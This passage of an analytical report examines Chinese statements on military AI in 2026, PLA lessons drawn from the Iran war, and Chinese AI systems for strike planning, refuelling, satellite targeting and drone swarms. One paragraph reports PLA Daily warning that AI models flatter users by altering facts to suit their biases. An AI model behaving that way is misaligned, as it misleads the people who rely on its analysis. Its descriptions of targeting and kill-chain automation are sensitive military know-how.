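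Some outlets also left out Jiang's qualifier "excessively". TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits in war*, from the Turkish state broadcaster, reports that Jiang objected to AI that may "affect war decisions", and the Indonesian site VOI says he warned against AI that influences them. Without the qualifier, he would be condemning much of what the PLA is trying to build. TRT World also cited Global Times for the claim that American forces had used AI extensively in Venezuela and Iran, but that was the premise of the reporter's question, not Jiang's statement.

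China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, had raised the subject two days before the ministry did. In *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*, Yang (2026) cited two Chinese scholars on the dangers of military AI. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said that models like Claude were too unpredictable for lethal autonomous weapons. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University observed that traditional arms control suits AI poorly because AI is hard to count or verify. Sun wanted tiered limits that governments could check, starting with the most dangerous lethal uses, rather than an "abstract call for a total ban". This is more practical than China's official proposal in Geneva. Yang also cited the UN's December resolution on autonomous weapons as a sign of urgency, but did not mention that China had abstained.

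Three weeks later, Li (2026), a columnist for the same newspaper, wrote a much angrier piece, *Do we want a world in which algorithms hold the trigger?*, accusing Washington of punishing Anthropic for having a conscience. Li called for a binding treaty, a moratorium on unreliable systems and strict rules for offensive autonomous weapons, "if not an outright ban". The column's heroes are an American company and an American judge, which suits foreign readers who might distrust a Chinese official. Li exaggerated Anthropic's power by suggesting that it had built a "kill switch"; the company had written terms but no technical means to enforce them. Unlike Jiang, Li raised Gaza, but blamed "some forces" without naming Israel. Neither Yang nor Li mentioned the PLA.

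The ministry posted the *Terminator* warning on its WeChat account, where Chinese readers could see it. They could also read advice that neither Yang nor Li gave China Daily's foreign readers. In 2025, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao co-wrote a Chinese journal article, *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, on the danger that American military AI poses to strategic stability. They recommended that China push for global rules and cooperate with the United States, but also that it greatly improve its own capability for intelligentized combat. Jiang's quoted remarks in China Daily covered red lines and communication between major powers, but not the military build-up.

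Writing for Chinese engineers was even more direct. *强军利器的人工智能技术* (Sun Bolin, 2026), an article in an automation journal, described AI as one of the important pillars of a stronger military. In April, PLA Daily urged the armed forces to adopt AI faster, according to Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*. Neither contradicted the ministry, which had never opposed military AI, but their emphasis was different. In this small sample, English-language readers heard mostly about the dangers of American AI, while Chinese readers also heard about what China should build in response.

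### Why Beijing spoke out

Observers can read Jiang's statement in at least four ways, some of which overlap. One is that Chinese officials are sincerely afraid of losing control of AI. This fear predates the war with Iran and extends beyond the armed forces. Xinhua (2025) reported from a forum in Beijing that many participants wanted humans to keep making life-and-death decisions. On 2 March 2026 China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026) carried extracts from an interview with Wu Hequan, a Chinese engineer, about the risks of civilian AI agents. The interview was originally given to a Chinese business newspaper, so the worry was not meant only for foreign readers. The Communist Party also has reasons to dislike weapons that act without orders, because it insists on command over its army.

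Chinese military writing shows less of this fear. *The rise of algorithmic war* (2026), an opinion article in Lebanon's Annahar, summarizes a RAND study that found that Chinese military authors largely ignore the known risks of military AI. That seems to conflict with Bresnick's study, which found many doubters, but he searched for articles about obstacles and strategic risks. The doubts are probably real among some specialists but rare in the literature as a whole. They are evidence that a Chinese official could mean what Jiang said, but they don't show that concern about AI is why the ministry published the statement that week.

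The statement could also have been an appeal to developing countries. Jiang put sovereignty near the top of his list, promised to work through the UN and was responding to attacks on two countries outside the Western alliances. Outlets in Kenya, Pakistan and Indonesia carried his warning within a day or so. This shows that the message spread, but not that any government changed its mind. A French news agency distributed much of the coverage, and a dramatic quotation about killer robots would spread anyway. Victor Gao, the think-tank commentator who spoke in Malaysia in September, made the appeal more openly. According to *AI becomes the new arms race*, he accused the United States of "AI for evil", a reversal of the Chinese slogan "AI for good", and presented China's open-source AI as a way to resist American dominance.

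A third explanation is that China was responding to American military superiority. Yuan (2026), writing for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, argues that armed forces with more advanced AI have clear advantages over those with less, and that this increasingly applies to nuclear forces too. After the opening strikes on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the political scientist Zheng Yongnian, who advises Beijing, said the operation showed how deeply AI had entered American combat power. He warned that China "risks repeating historical mistakes" if its own AI stays mostly in entertainment and civilian industry, according to The Defense Post's *China Adviser Warns AI Gap With US After Khamenei Killing*.

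This explanation accounts for the most evidence. If Chinese officials think the United States is ahead, they have reason both to demand limits on it and to build faster themselves. Ding and Jiang Tianjiao recommended doing both a year before the war. The explanation also fits Jiang's decision to oppose the pursuit of "absolute military hegemony" without objecting to a lead itself. His concern about runaway technology could still be sincere.

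The most cynical reading is that the criticism was cover for China's own programme. *Silver Tongued* (Ellis, 2026), a master's thesis from a university in Taiwan, starts from a pattern that earlier researchers had described, in which China promotes rules for autonomous weapons abroad while developing the technology at home. The China-Global South Project relays a Washington Post report that some Chinese companies, including firms with links to the PLA, used AI and satellite images during the war to track American forces and publicize their movements. Tracking ships is different from letting an algorithm kill, but it is still a military use of AI in the war that Jiang was criticizing.

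China did not hide its programme, so "cover" is still slightly the wrong word. But the criticism required China to change very little, because every restriction Jiang proposed was vague enough for the PLA to claim it already complied. A definition of "excessive" influence that bound both Chinese and American commanders would have been better evidence of sincerity.

No American official seems to have answered Jiang directly. *Streamlining the kill chain* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Admiral Cooper posted his video about AI in the Iran campaign on the same day. His assurance that humans make the final decisions about what to shoot addresses the fourth objection, but he was more likely thinking of critics at home. The clearest American argument had come earlier, from an anonymous person familiar with the Pentagon's stance, in the report about Chinese power grids that a journalist read to Mao Ning.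 That person justified the AI cyber tools as "a response to what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails". Ding and Jiang Tianjiao make a similar case for a Chinese build-up, with the countries reversed.

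## March to August 2026: what Chinese military writers concluded from the Iran war

The PLA's first public list of lessons from the war with Iran did not mention AI. In early March 2026, soon after the bombing began, China Military Bugle posted a graphic in Chinese and English headed "Five Lessons From U.S.-Israeli Strikes On Iran". The PLA News Media Center runs the Bugle's accounts on Chinese and foreign social media. The Cipher Brief, an American national security website, reproduced all 27 words of the graphic. The "deadliest threat" was "the enemy within", the "costliest miscalculation" was "blind faith in peace" and the "cruelest paradox" was "the illusion of victory". The other two lessons were the "logic of superior firepower" and self-reliance.

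Most of this concerns politics and morale. The United States had attacked Iran while the two countries were negotiating. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thought the PLA was using this to teach its troops to prepare constantly for war and distrust Americans. She took the "enemy within" to mean Iranians who had worked with Israel. Others also connected the phrase with Xi's purge of senior Chinese officers. Shen Dingli, an international relations scholar in Shanghai, said the war had shown that the United States was "a real tiger", not a paper one.

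American firepower in Iran included AI, and self-reliance could include making chips at home, but the graphic stated neither. It was made to rally soldiers, so it is also poor evidence of what PLA analysts were studying at the time. By 1 April, *PLA Watch #18*, an Asia Society newsletter (Morris, Gao and Cheng 2026), had reported a marked increase in PLA writing about AI in war. Several of the articles it covered described AI as valuable for helping commanders understand a battle and act on it faster than the enemy. Some also warned of a "Tacitus Trap", a term in Chinese political writing for the point at which people distrust a government so much that they disbelieve it even when it tells the truth. Applied to AI, it means that after enough unexplained errors, officers would ignore the software's good advice along with the bad.

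### The commentary of 23 April

According to Liu's report for the South China Morning Post, a PLA Daily commentary on 23 April said the Iran campaign was the first in which AI had been used throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning and assessment. The commentary called AI a "core engine" that was reshaping warfare and said AI-driven war had reached a "turning point".

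PLA Daily saw a "turning point" because the campaign had "practically demonstrated and validated" what AI could do for an army. Since 2017, Chinese theorists had described this kind of war mostly from exercises, simulations and other countries' partial experience. Now, in the newspaper's view, the world's strongest military had fought that way on a large scale. A turning point is still less than a new form of war. Another PLA Daily writer proposed a test in 2019 that also requires changes in organization and methods, and one air campaign can't show that those changes have happened.

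The claim that this was a first is hard to check because it covers the whole cycle, and public accounts of AI in the Iran war contain much less about damage assessment than about sorting information, identifying targets and suggesting weapons. Chuanguan News, a state outlet in Sichuan province, similarly reports in *深度运用于美伊冲突，AI是否正在改变战争？* that large AI models entered the command centre of a war for the first time in history. That could be right, unless Claude's reported role in the Caracas raid two months earlier was similar.

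PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, had a reason to favour accounts that gave AI the largest role in the American campaign, because they made Chinese adoption look more urgent. In March, the defence ministry's spokesman had relied on the same incomplete record to warn that AI had too much influence on war decisions. Six weeks later, PLA Daily cited that influence as a reason for China to buy more AI.

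The commentary called rapid conversion of AI into combat power "inevitable" and necessary if the PLA was to gain the advantage in future wars. Liu lists what the newspaper wanted AI to do:

| Task | What AI should do |
|---|---|
| Early warning | Identify and track targets in real time, warn of threats, predict the enemy's intentions |
| Command | Simulate battles, draft several plans and compare them numerically, respond to sudden threats within seconds |
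| Logistics | Predict repairs and supply needs, run warehouses, carry supplies over the "last mile" to the front without drivers |
| Munitions and drones | Guide weapons to targets despite jamming, let drones form up and attack as swarms |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | Detect intrusions, recognize signals, jam the enemy and resist jamming |
| Public opinion | Screen for disinformation and stop it spreading |
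| "Anti-AI" | Disrupt the opponent's own AI-enabled kill chains |

The commentary's recommendations for AI in early warning and command resemble what American officers have said about AI in Iran. But Admiral Cooper and his spokesman did not mention drone swarms or driverless supply runs in their statements. The commentary therefore used evidence about one kind of AI to recommend several others, including swarms, which Chinese theorists had wanted long before the war.

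The newspaper also told the PLA to keep to the "human-in-the-loop" principle when combining crewed and uncrewed forces. But it wanted homing weapons that keep working despite jamming, which may prevent anyone from communicating with them. The two demands are compatible only if approval before launch is enough to satisfy the principle. A response within seconds would also leave an officer at headquarters hardly any time to approve anything.

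### Why the algorithms needed years of preparation

Other military researchers also gave AI a large role but focused more on what it depends on. *What China’s PLA says it is learning from the Iran war*, an August opinion article in Breaking Defense by retired US Army officer Tye Graham, is the most useful English-language guide to these researchers because it names them and their institutions. Many work at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institution for doctrine.

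Kuang Lasheng, a researcher there, argued that the Americans could target quickly because they had spent years recruiting human sources, intercepting signals, mapping people's daily routines and rehearsing. Kuang called this "pre-positioned intelligence preparation" and warned that even a powerful algorithm is of little use when its data are unreliable or out of date. The strike on the school in Minab supports his warning, if the preliminary American inquiry was right that the coordinates came from old data.

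If Kuang is right, the PLA would need years of current intelligence on every base and launcher it might want to hit, as well as its own version of Maven, to reproduce the American campaign. His argument also suggests how "anti-AI" might work. A defender could park convincing decoys where an enemy satellite will photograph them. The enemy's software would then rank the decoys as targets and officers would fire missiles at them, even if the defender had never tampered with the software.

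Xu Fangming, also of the Academy, wrote in PLA Daily on 13 April that the war had sped up a shift from "human-led linear killing" to AI-enabled "kill webs". In a linear kill chain, a drone sends its sighting to one headquarters, which passes it to one missile battery, and the loss of any link stops the attack. In a web, the drone can send the same sighting to whichever ship, aircraft or battery is still connected. AI is useful because there may be hundreds of routes to choose from quickly.

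Theorists at the National University of Defense Technology studied the Maven Smart System. They placed AI throughout the web, from combining intelligence and ranking targets to planning routes and conducting autonomous attacks. American officials have not acknowledged that Maven conducted autonomous attacks in Iran. PLA interest in the system lasted into the autumn, when China Military Online published *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("US military uses Maven system to drive intelligent transformation").

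Military use of AI also gives an enemy new targets. Zhao Lei and Liu Ning of the PLA's National Defense University argued in the newspaper Guangming Daily on 12 April that kill chains and supply chains are merging, which makes ports, pipelines, power stations and data centres worth attacking. In May a think tank affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security paid particular attention to commercial cloud and data centres. If a military's targeting software runs in a few large commercial data centres, destroying them could slow every strike it plans and would also cut off the hospitals and banks that use the same servers.

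The war had not settled a long-standing disagreement among Chinese military writers over how much to leave to machines. InternetUA reported in August that the issue of China Military Science with General Zhu's proposal for automated decisions also carried a more cautious article by scholars from two PLA universities. They wanted algorithms to help commanders process information and develop their plans.

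### Lessons in which AI counts for less

Much of what Chinese analysts learned from the Iran war had little to do with AI. RSIS's *150 Days of Iran War* (2026), a July commentary from a research school in Singapore, doesn't discuss AI. It draws on Xinhua, the Party journal Qiushi and researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. These are civilian sources, so the commentary is better evidence of the wider Chinese debate than of PLA thinking.

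Defense One's *What is the Chinese military thinking about the Iran war?* is a fictional secret memo from a PLA analyst, which the American writer Peter W. Singer wrote in June. His guesses are informed, and several match what Chinese researchers have published, but the memo isn't evidence of what any Chinese officer believes.

Iran's survival counted against the view that speed would decide the war. The opening strikes killed Khamenei and destroyed important military targets, but CICIR's analysts judged that the campaign became less effective as Iranian resistance hardened and Iran moved to close the Strait of Hormuz. Kumar (2026), in *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026*, attributes Iran's survival to buried facilities and mobile launchers that moved after firing. Kumar, an analyst at the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, names few of his Chinese sources. But the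 Academy's Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei reached a related conclusion on 12 April, according to Breaking Defense. They stressed distributed command and backup headquarters, so that a force can keep fighting after it loses its central command.

The PLA reserves final responsibility for Xi, which makes this advice hard to follow. A backup headquarters is useful only if its officers are allowed to make decisions. AI could help them by drafting the orders that a destroyed headquarters would have sent, but the Party would still have to trust whoever approved those orders.

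Chinese writers also noticed how quickly the United States used up its munitions. According to Kumar, it used nearly 80 SM-3s, which are ship-launched missile interceptors, in 12 days, or about a year's production. Singer's memo includes an estimate that it used 150 THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles. The memo also puts American purchases at 12 a year, and at that rate replacing them would take more than 12 years.

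Faster targeting can make a shortage of precision weapons worse. Suppose an air force has 10,000 of them and fires two at each target. At 300 targets a day, about the American average after the first day, its stock lasts almost 17 days. If better software raises that to 1,000 targets a day, the stock lasts five days, though the software may save some weapons by choosing better targets.

Cheap drones created the same problem for the defenders. At Defense One's prices, one Patriot interceptor costs as much as 195 Iranian drones at $20,000 each. Tian and Wang described Iran's method as "systems guerrilla warfare", in which a weaker country wears down an expensive military system with cheap weapons. Many such drones are fairly simple, and their advantage is their low price and large numbers. Writers linked to the PLA Air Force therefore wanted cheaper sensors and interceptors alongside advanced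 ones, though they also wanted drones that cooperate with less human direction.

There is less evidence that PLA writers drew lessons from America's failure to turn military success into political results. Singer attributes this idea to his imaginary analyst, who calls the United States a tactical master and a strategic amateur, but the real sources for it are mostly civilian. RSIS reports that Chinese analysts blamed Trump, whose temperament they thought suited short operations with quick returns. By late July, the memorandum meant to settle the conflict had apparently collapsed, and both sides were attacking again. The phrase "the illusion of victory" in the March graphic might refer to this kind of failure, but Shen read it as a warning against complacency inside the PLA.

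A president can't learn from target-ranking software what destroying the targets will achieve. RSIS expects this lesson to make China more confident, because the war exposed the limits of American power. That confidence differs sharply from the fear in the March post, and it could weaken the argument that China must copy American AI to be safe. The military press had not drawn that conclusion. In November, PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026) described AI as empowering every stage of operations, much as the April commentary had.

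### Is the PLA reading its own plans into the war?

*Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics*, a June 2026 study from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, argues that earlier beliefs and investments are probably distorting what the PLA learns. It covers drones in Ukraine and the Middle East rather than AI in general. The institute examined discussions in PLA Daily, People's Daily, Xinhua and the state broadcaster CCTV, some academic articles, and public information about Chinese drone purchases and exercises.

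Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University found in *Rightsizing Chinese Military Lessons from Ukraine* that many potential lessons of the war in Ukraine confirmed strategies the PLA had been considering for years. Chinese writing on the Iran war shows the same pattern. Breaking Defense describes studies by the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering that had already proposed combining drone video, satellite images and signals intelligence to produce plans and direct weapons. After the Iran war began, Chinese writers found the same architecture in the American campaign.

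If the earlier plans were sound, an impartial observer would also have found that the war supported them, so this agreement doesn't prove bias. Writers show bias when they ignore evidence from a war that contradicts the plans.

On 25 March PLA Daily cited the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East to argue that AI-driven swarms would be the next stage of drone warfare. But according to *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics*, neither conflict had seen widespread use of AI-enabled swarms. In Ukraine the dominant drones were small, cheap ones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. The PLA Daily writers knew that jamming hampered such drones and expected AI to solve the problem. They may be right about the future, but swarms were used too little in these wars to show that they work.

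PLA Daily's treatment of Rubikon, a Russian centre for drone warfare, is a better example of selective reading. A commentary on 12 March praised Rubikon's battlefield successes and the way it connects front-line units with developers, but left out the cheap, expendable drones on which many of those successes depended. Another commentary that mentioned Rubikon argued that unmanned war doesn't necessarily cost less, citing American drones worth millions of dollars.

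The institute thinks fear makes this worse. Xi's purge has removed more than 100 senior officials since 2022 and left the Central Military Commission with two of its seven members, including Xi. About 60 per cent of them came from the operational side of the PLA, where new ways of fighting would probably originate. Xi has made intelligentization a priority, so an officer who concludes from the Iran war that it matters less than cheap drones has little to gain by publishing that view.

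There are also good arguments against this view. The institute says that its study is not comprehensive, that the PLA is experimenting with cheaper systems, and that the Chinese approach may eventually prove better. The study's sources are also public. Part of PLA Daily's job is to explain the leadership's policies to soldiers, so its articles will tend to support those policies. Classified studies may be much more critical.

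Some of the institute's evidence could support the opposite conclusion. The institute treats the conversion of more than 200 obsolete J-6 fighters into one-way attack drones as a sign that the PLA still favours swarms. But using up old aircraft to exhaust an enemy's interceptors looks very much like the attrition that the institute says the PLA is overlooking. The military newspaper's March article on victory through quantity also called for masses of cheap drones.

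The military press also criticized AI. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reported in June that PLA Daily saw a "severe threat" in models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. This could affect how an army learns, because a staff that already believes in swarms could ask such a model to analyse the Iran war and get its own opinion back with supporting statistics. *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms"), published in PLA Daily in October, argued that technical superiority doesn't automatically become fighting power. It said that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organization, tactics and command as well as technology.

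The charge of bias is therefore well supported for swarms but only partly for the rest. The war gave Chinese writers real evidence for what they already believed about decision support, though PLA Daily overstated that evidence. They also accepted lessons about munitions and cheap drones, but these were easy to accept because Chinese researchers had studied both problems before the war. China's manufacturing capacity also gives its writers good reason to believe that the side with more weapons wins.

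Lessons that would be hard for the PLA to adopt are a better test. Acting on Kuang's argument would mean years of checking and updating data, with little to display publicly. Distributed command would require the Party to let junior officers make decisions when they lose contact with headquarters. For drones, *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* suggests watching whether the PLA trains large numbers of pilots for small attack drones and forms them into companies within ordinary brigades. As of August, Breaking Defense found no proof in the Chinese publications that the PLA had turned any lesson from Iran into doctrine, new units or purchases.

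## 2025 to 2026: the AI systems China is building for strikes and command

On 2 August 2026, Chinese state television presented an air force system that helps plan mass air strikes. It does much the same work as Maven did for the Americans in the war with Iran, and some comparable Chinese projects began before that war. Almost everything known about these projects comes from the PLA, its press or the developers. They are also at very different stages, and an algorithm that works in a paper is still far from ready for daily use by crews.

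| System | Function | Developer | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike planner | Ranks targets, assigns formations, orders the waves of attack | Air force team under Deng Jianping | Large exercise, several air force tasks | State television |
| Tanker dispatch system | Plans which aircraft to refuel and when | Air force technicians | In service | Military newspaper |
| Flight debriefing system | Turns flight data into a report for pilots | One air force unit | Trial in several units | Military newspaper |
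| Air Target Agent System | Plans and carries out the analysis of satellite images | Aerospace researchers | Paper | University journal |
| "Digital chief of staff" | Reads intelligence reports, recommends deployments | PLA and National University of Defense Technology | Unclear | Second-hand press report |
| Intelligent Precision Strike System | Runs a strike up to the command to fire | Norinco, a state arms company | Unclear | American defence press |

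### The air strike planner

The original report, CCTV News's *智能系统让规模打击分秒不差* (2026), is mostly a profile of Deng, an officer who spent 20 years testing missiles in the Gobi desert. Air force exercises had grown to several hundred targets and dozens of formations, too many for older methods of calculation. If any of 40 formations could attack any of 300 targets, there would be about 10<sup>480</sup> ways to assign one formation to each target, not counting the choice of weapons and times. No computer can check them all, so a planner has to search for a good plan without knowing whether it is the best.

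Deng's team found writing the code easier than working out the logic of the battle, which links targets, firepower, the route through enemy defences and the expected damage. Fifteen days before an exercise, the core module failed its first virtual test, and the requirements suddenly doubled. The team barely slept for a week. According to CCTV, the system supported more than 100 tactical units during the exercise in a joint strike that was accurate to the second.

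CCTV presents this as a story of devotion, but it also means the air force relied on the software about two weeks after a central part of it had failed. That left little time to look for less obvious faults. An exercise may not expose them unless the opposing side behaves in ways the programmers did not expect.

Foreign readers mostly learned of the system through the South China Morning Post. Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) followed that newspaper, as did the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, which added that commanders keep the final decision. Łysoń (2026), in *Chiny przyspieszyły najtrudniejszą część wojny*, gives a fuller account, including a live-fire test with missiles and guided bombs. He points out that outsiders don't know whether the system uses machine learning, conventional optimization, stored rules or simulation, so readers can learn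 very little from the label "AI". Outsiders also don't know how often officers correct its plans, whether it outperforms an ordinary staff, or how it responds to decoys. If an enemy misled it about a radar's position, it could quickly produce a plan that fits the false data very well but is wrong for the real situation.

### How software can plan an air operation

*Collaborative mission schedule management method for air battle management* (Song, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), published in a Chinese aviation journal, presents a method for the same kind of problem. There is no public evidence that Deng's team uses it, but it shows what such software can do. The paper starts by criticizing plans for large air operations because they collapse as soon as fighting starts.

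The method takes a mission and breaks it down into actions for each formation. The planner also needs rules about the order of those actions. Suppose bombers may start their run only when another formation starts jamming the enemy's radars, and the jamming aircraft must refuel first. The software then makes the bombers wait for the refuelling too. It can build the whole timetable, or check one that people have drawn up and remove the conflicts.

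Song and colleagues optimize the plans with NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm. It starts with many candidate plans, combines and alters them, favours those that no other plan beats on every goal, and repeats. For instance, plan A might destroy 90 targets in three hours, plan B 80 targets in two hours, and plan C 75 targets in two and a half. Plan C is dropped because B destroys more targets in less time. A and B are kept because neither beats the other on both goals.

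The output is therefore a set of good plans with different strengths, and somebody has to choose one. A commander could do this well, because the choice depends on priorities. But a programmer could also make the choice in advance with a fixed rule, such as always taking the fastest plan, and the commander might never see the alternatives.

Once the operation begins, a second algorithm compares events with the timetable and adjusts it. These adjustments complicate human approval. If a commander approves a strike for 6 a.m. and the software moves it to 8 a.m. because a tanker is late, the street beside the target may have filled with people. The commander's approval did not take those people into account. An army that wanted meaningful approval would have to decide which changes require the commander to approve the strike again.

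Song and colleagues tested the method in Mozi, a Chinese wargaming simulator, using a publicly available scenario. They ran four trials: one without disturbances, one with disturbances but no controller, one with disturbances and the controller, and one with disturbances too large for the controller. The method produced plans without conflicts and kept the mission on schedule as long as the disturbances stayed within the controller's limit. This is a fair test of whether the controller helps, but it doesn't show whether the software plans better than officers do, because no trial included a human staff. The limit is also a serious weakness, since an enemy will try to cause more disruption than the plan can handle.

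### From fuel gauges to command posts

The clearest case of AI in regular service is in aerial refuelling rather than target selection. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that China's air force has installed a dispatch system on its YY-20 tanker aircraft. The system monitors the surrounding airspace, calculates how much fuel friendly aircraft have left and draws up a refuelling plan in real time. Pilots receive its output as recommendations. According to Liu in *China's PLA reveals AI-assisted aerial refuelling tech*, PLA Daily announced the system in March 2026, days after an American tanker crashed in the Middle East.

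Refuelling is a sensible first use of AI because aircraft measure their own fuel, nobody on the friendly side is trying to falsify the readings, and a bad recommendation soon becomes obvious. Identifying a possible missile launcher in a satellite image is harder. The system has to infer what the object is, the enemy may be trying to disguise it, and a mistake may go unnoticed for longer.

In April 2026, Chinese researchers presented the Air Target Agent System, in which a language model plans the analysis of satellite images and other programs, called agents, carry it out. Kong (2026), in *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting*, traces the system to a paper in the Journal of Space Engineering University. The researchers demonstrated it on images of a port and said that it cuts analysis time and gets past obstacles without human help. *China unveils AI system to automate satellite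 targeting and surveillance* (2026), a version of the same article in The Star, calls the publication a first step towards transparency, since the American systems in Iran are secret. This comparison is too kind to China, because a research paper shows what its writers have tried but doesn't reveal what the PLA uses.

The evidence is weakest for AI in command posts. MyTech Myanmar's *China's military AI beats human commanders with 43% faster decisions* describes a "digital chief of staff" built on a language model. It can supposedly process 90 intelligence reports at once and make decisions up to 43 per cent faster than human commanders. That figure is ambiguous, because if a commander needs ten minutes, the software might need 5.7 (43 per cent less time) or about seven (43 per cent more speed). "Up to" also means this was the best result, and a fast decision can still be wrong. Without details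 of the underlying test, the figure is more a promotional claim than evidence.

Norinco's Intelligent Precision Strike System would take over more of the kill chain than any of these systems. A year before the Iran war, Defense One (2025) described it as performing nearly every step by itself except the command to fire. The software finds the target, gathers the evidence and prepares the attack before a person gives the order. Defense One connects the system with the PLA's wider effort to combine data from many units into "dynamic kill networks".

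### Drones with crews and drones in swarms

In November, state broadcaster CCTV's *攻击-11首次实弹攻击，首发命中！细节揭秘* (2026) showed the first live strike by the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone. Shi Xiaoran and Fu Ting, two of the first women the air force has trained to operate drones, took part with their comrades, and the first shot hit. The drone had a crew on the ground. In January, Xinmin Weekly (2026), a Shanghai magazine, had published a journalist's forecast that an improved GJ-11 might gain autonomous decision functions.

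Swarms rely far more on software. EurAsian Times (2026) reported a Chinese test in March in which one operator controlled 96 drones. Wang Yunfei, a Chinese military commentator, said such a swarm could attack air defences in several waves from different directions, or circle over a target and watch it before striking. If all 96 drones found something to attack within ten minutes and the operator had to approve each attack, the operator would have about six seconds for each. Lavender's users in Gaza reportedly took about 20 seconds per target. The operator could instead approve one attack by the whole swarm, but then the software would probably decide which drone hits which target.

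Global Times' *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut* (2026) describes footage from August that shows three types of air force reconnaissance drone supplying intelligence to the army, navy and Rocket Force. The narrator describes two aircraft returning home while a GJ-3A takes over the tracking. None of this requires much AI, but a strike planner needs such links to be useful.

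### DeepSeek, and companies that track American bombers

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so the PLA can run them on its own networks without asking the company. A dispute over contract terms like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon would therefore have little practical effect, even if DeepSeek wanted one.

Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco had shown a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can drive itself at up to 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters also described a DeepSeek-based system at Xi'an Technological University that assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The researchers said human planners would need 48 hours. That figure looks more like an estimate than a test result, because a team of 20 working without sleep could spend less than six minutes of one person's time on each scenario, which is hardly enough to assess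 a battle.

Loosley's *China's military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point"* (2026), a mailing-list post, lists a South China Morning Post headline about a Chinese company that "said it used AI to track US bomber movements over Iran". As far as anyone has shown, this was a commercial project. The claim is the company's own, and a company looking for customers has reason to exaggerate. Finding a parked bomber in a commercial satellite photograph is also much easier than following one in flight closely enough to shoot at it. The tracking shows a capability that the PLA could buy, but doesn't show that the PLA used it against American forces.

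### What the PLA has asked suppliers for

Procurement notices are probably more reliable than television footage, because they are written for suppliers who have to deliver something. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, which Bresnick and two colleagues published with CSET in September 2025, analysed 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. It found that many of the organizations that won more than one contract were fairly young companies with no declared state ownership. The Reuters investigation found about a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

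For another CSET study, Emelia Probasco, Bresnick and Cole McFaul read thousands of procurement documents to find out what the PLA wants AI to do. Bresnick and McFaul also worked on the study of contract awards, so the two studies are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the PLA wants decision systems that anticipate an opponent's movements and make up for the PLA's lack of combat experience. Its officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields and model enemy behaviour. The researchers contrast this with American projects such as Maven, which focus more on planning and managing forces.

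In several documents, buyers explicitly ask for deepfake technology, which the PLA regards as a way to shape public opinion and mislead an opponent during a conflict. When PLA Daily listed the uses of AI in April 2026, its entry on public opinion covered screening for disinformation and stopping its spread, but the buyers also want to produce disinformation.

Public procurement notices are good evidence of what the PLA wants to buy, but they reveal little about what its forces could do if a war began now. Neither a notice nor a contract award shows that the product worked. Public notices also omit secret purchases, which probably include the PLA's most sensitive targeting software.

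### What holds the programme back

American export controls limit the supply of advanced chips. At least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese military were trying to obtain Nvidia chips, according to InternetUA's summary of the Bloomberg report, which suggests that Chinese chips don't meet all their needs. The shortage affects some projects much more than others. Training a large language model takes thousands of advanced chips, but a scheduling algorithm like the one Song and colleagues used can probably run on ordinary computers, so export controls do little to limit strike planning.

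Data is still a problem, though the air force is making progress. In July, PLA Daily described a unit whose pilots used to stay up late interpreting flight data by hand. A team spent a year building software that compares each flight with parameters the pilot sets beforehand and produces a report when the plane lands. Several units are now testing it. The tool is modest, but it gives the air force digital records in a consistent form, which many Chinese specialists had complained it lacked.

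Those records still come from training. China is studying the drone war in Ukraine more systematically than any other outside power, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026), but an army can learn only so much from a war it isn't fighting. Software that predicts an enemy's movements doesn't solve this problem, because a simulated American commander behaves the way Chinese officers expect.

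Connecting the parts is another difficulty. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, treat integration as the key to the PLA's plans, drawing on more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers and on statements by senior officers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed engineering research on planning how crews prepare and load munitions for carrier aircraft. This work takes place on China's own ships, outside combat. They found that planning methods adapt poorly, that awareness of the work in progress is inadequate, and that people and machines do not yet schedule it well together.

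The purges also raise a problem of trust. *China-Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) reports that the PLA used its procurement website in August 2026 to ask suppliers, bidding agencies, evaluation experts and soldiers to report corruption in purchases for the Rocket Force. It had made a similar appeal about the air force in December 2025. Corruption could do particular damage with AI because poor performance can be harder to detect than a missile that doesn't fly. If an AI planner recommends slightly worse targets than a good officer would, the flaw can go unnoticed for years when the people testing it have an interest in its success.

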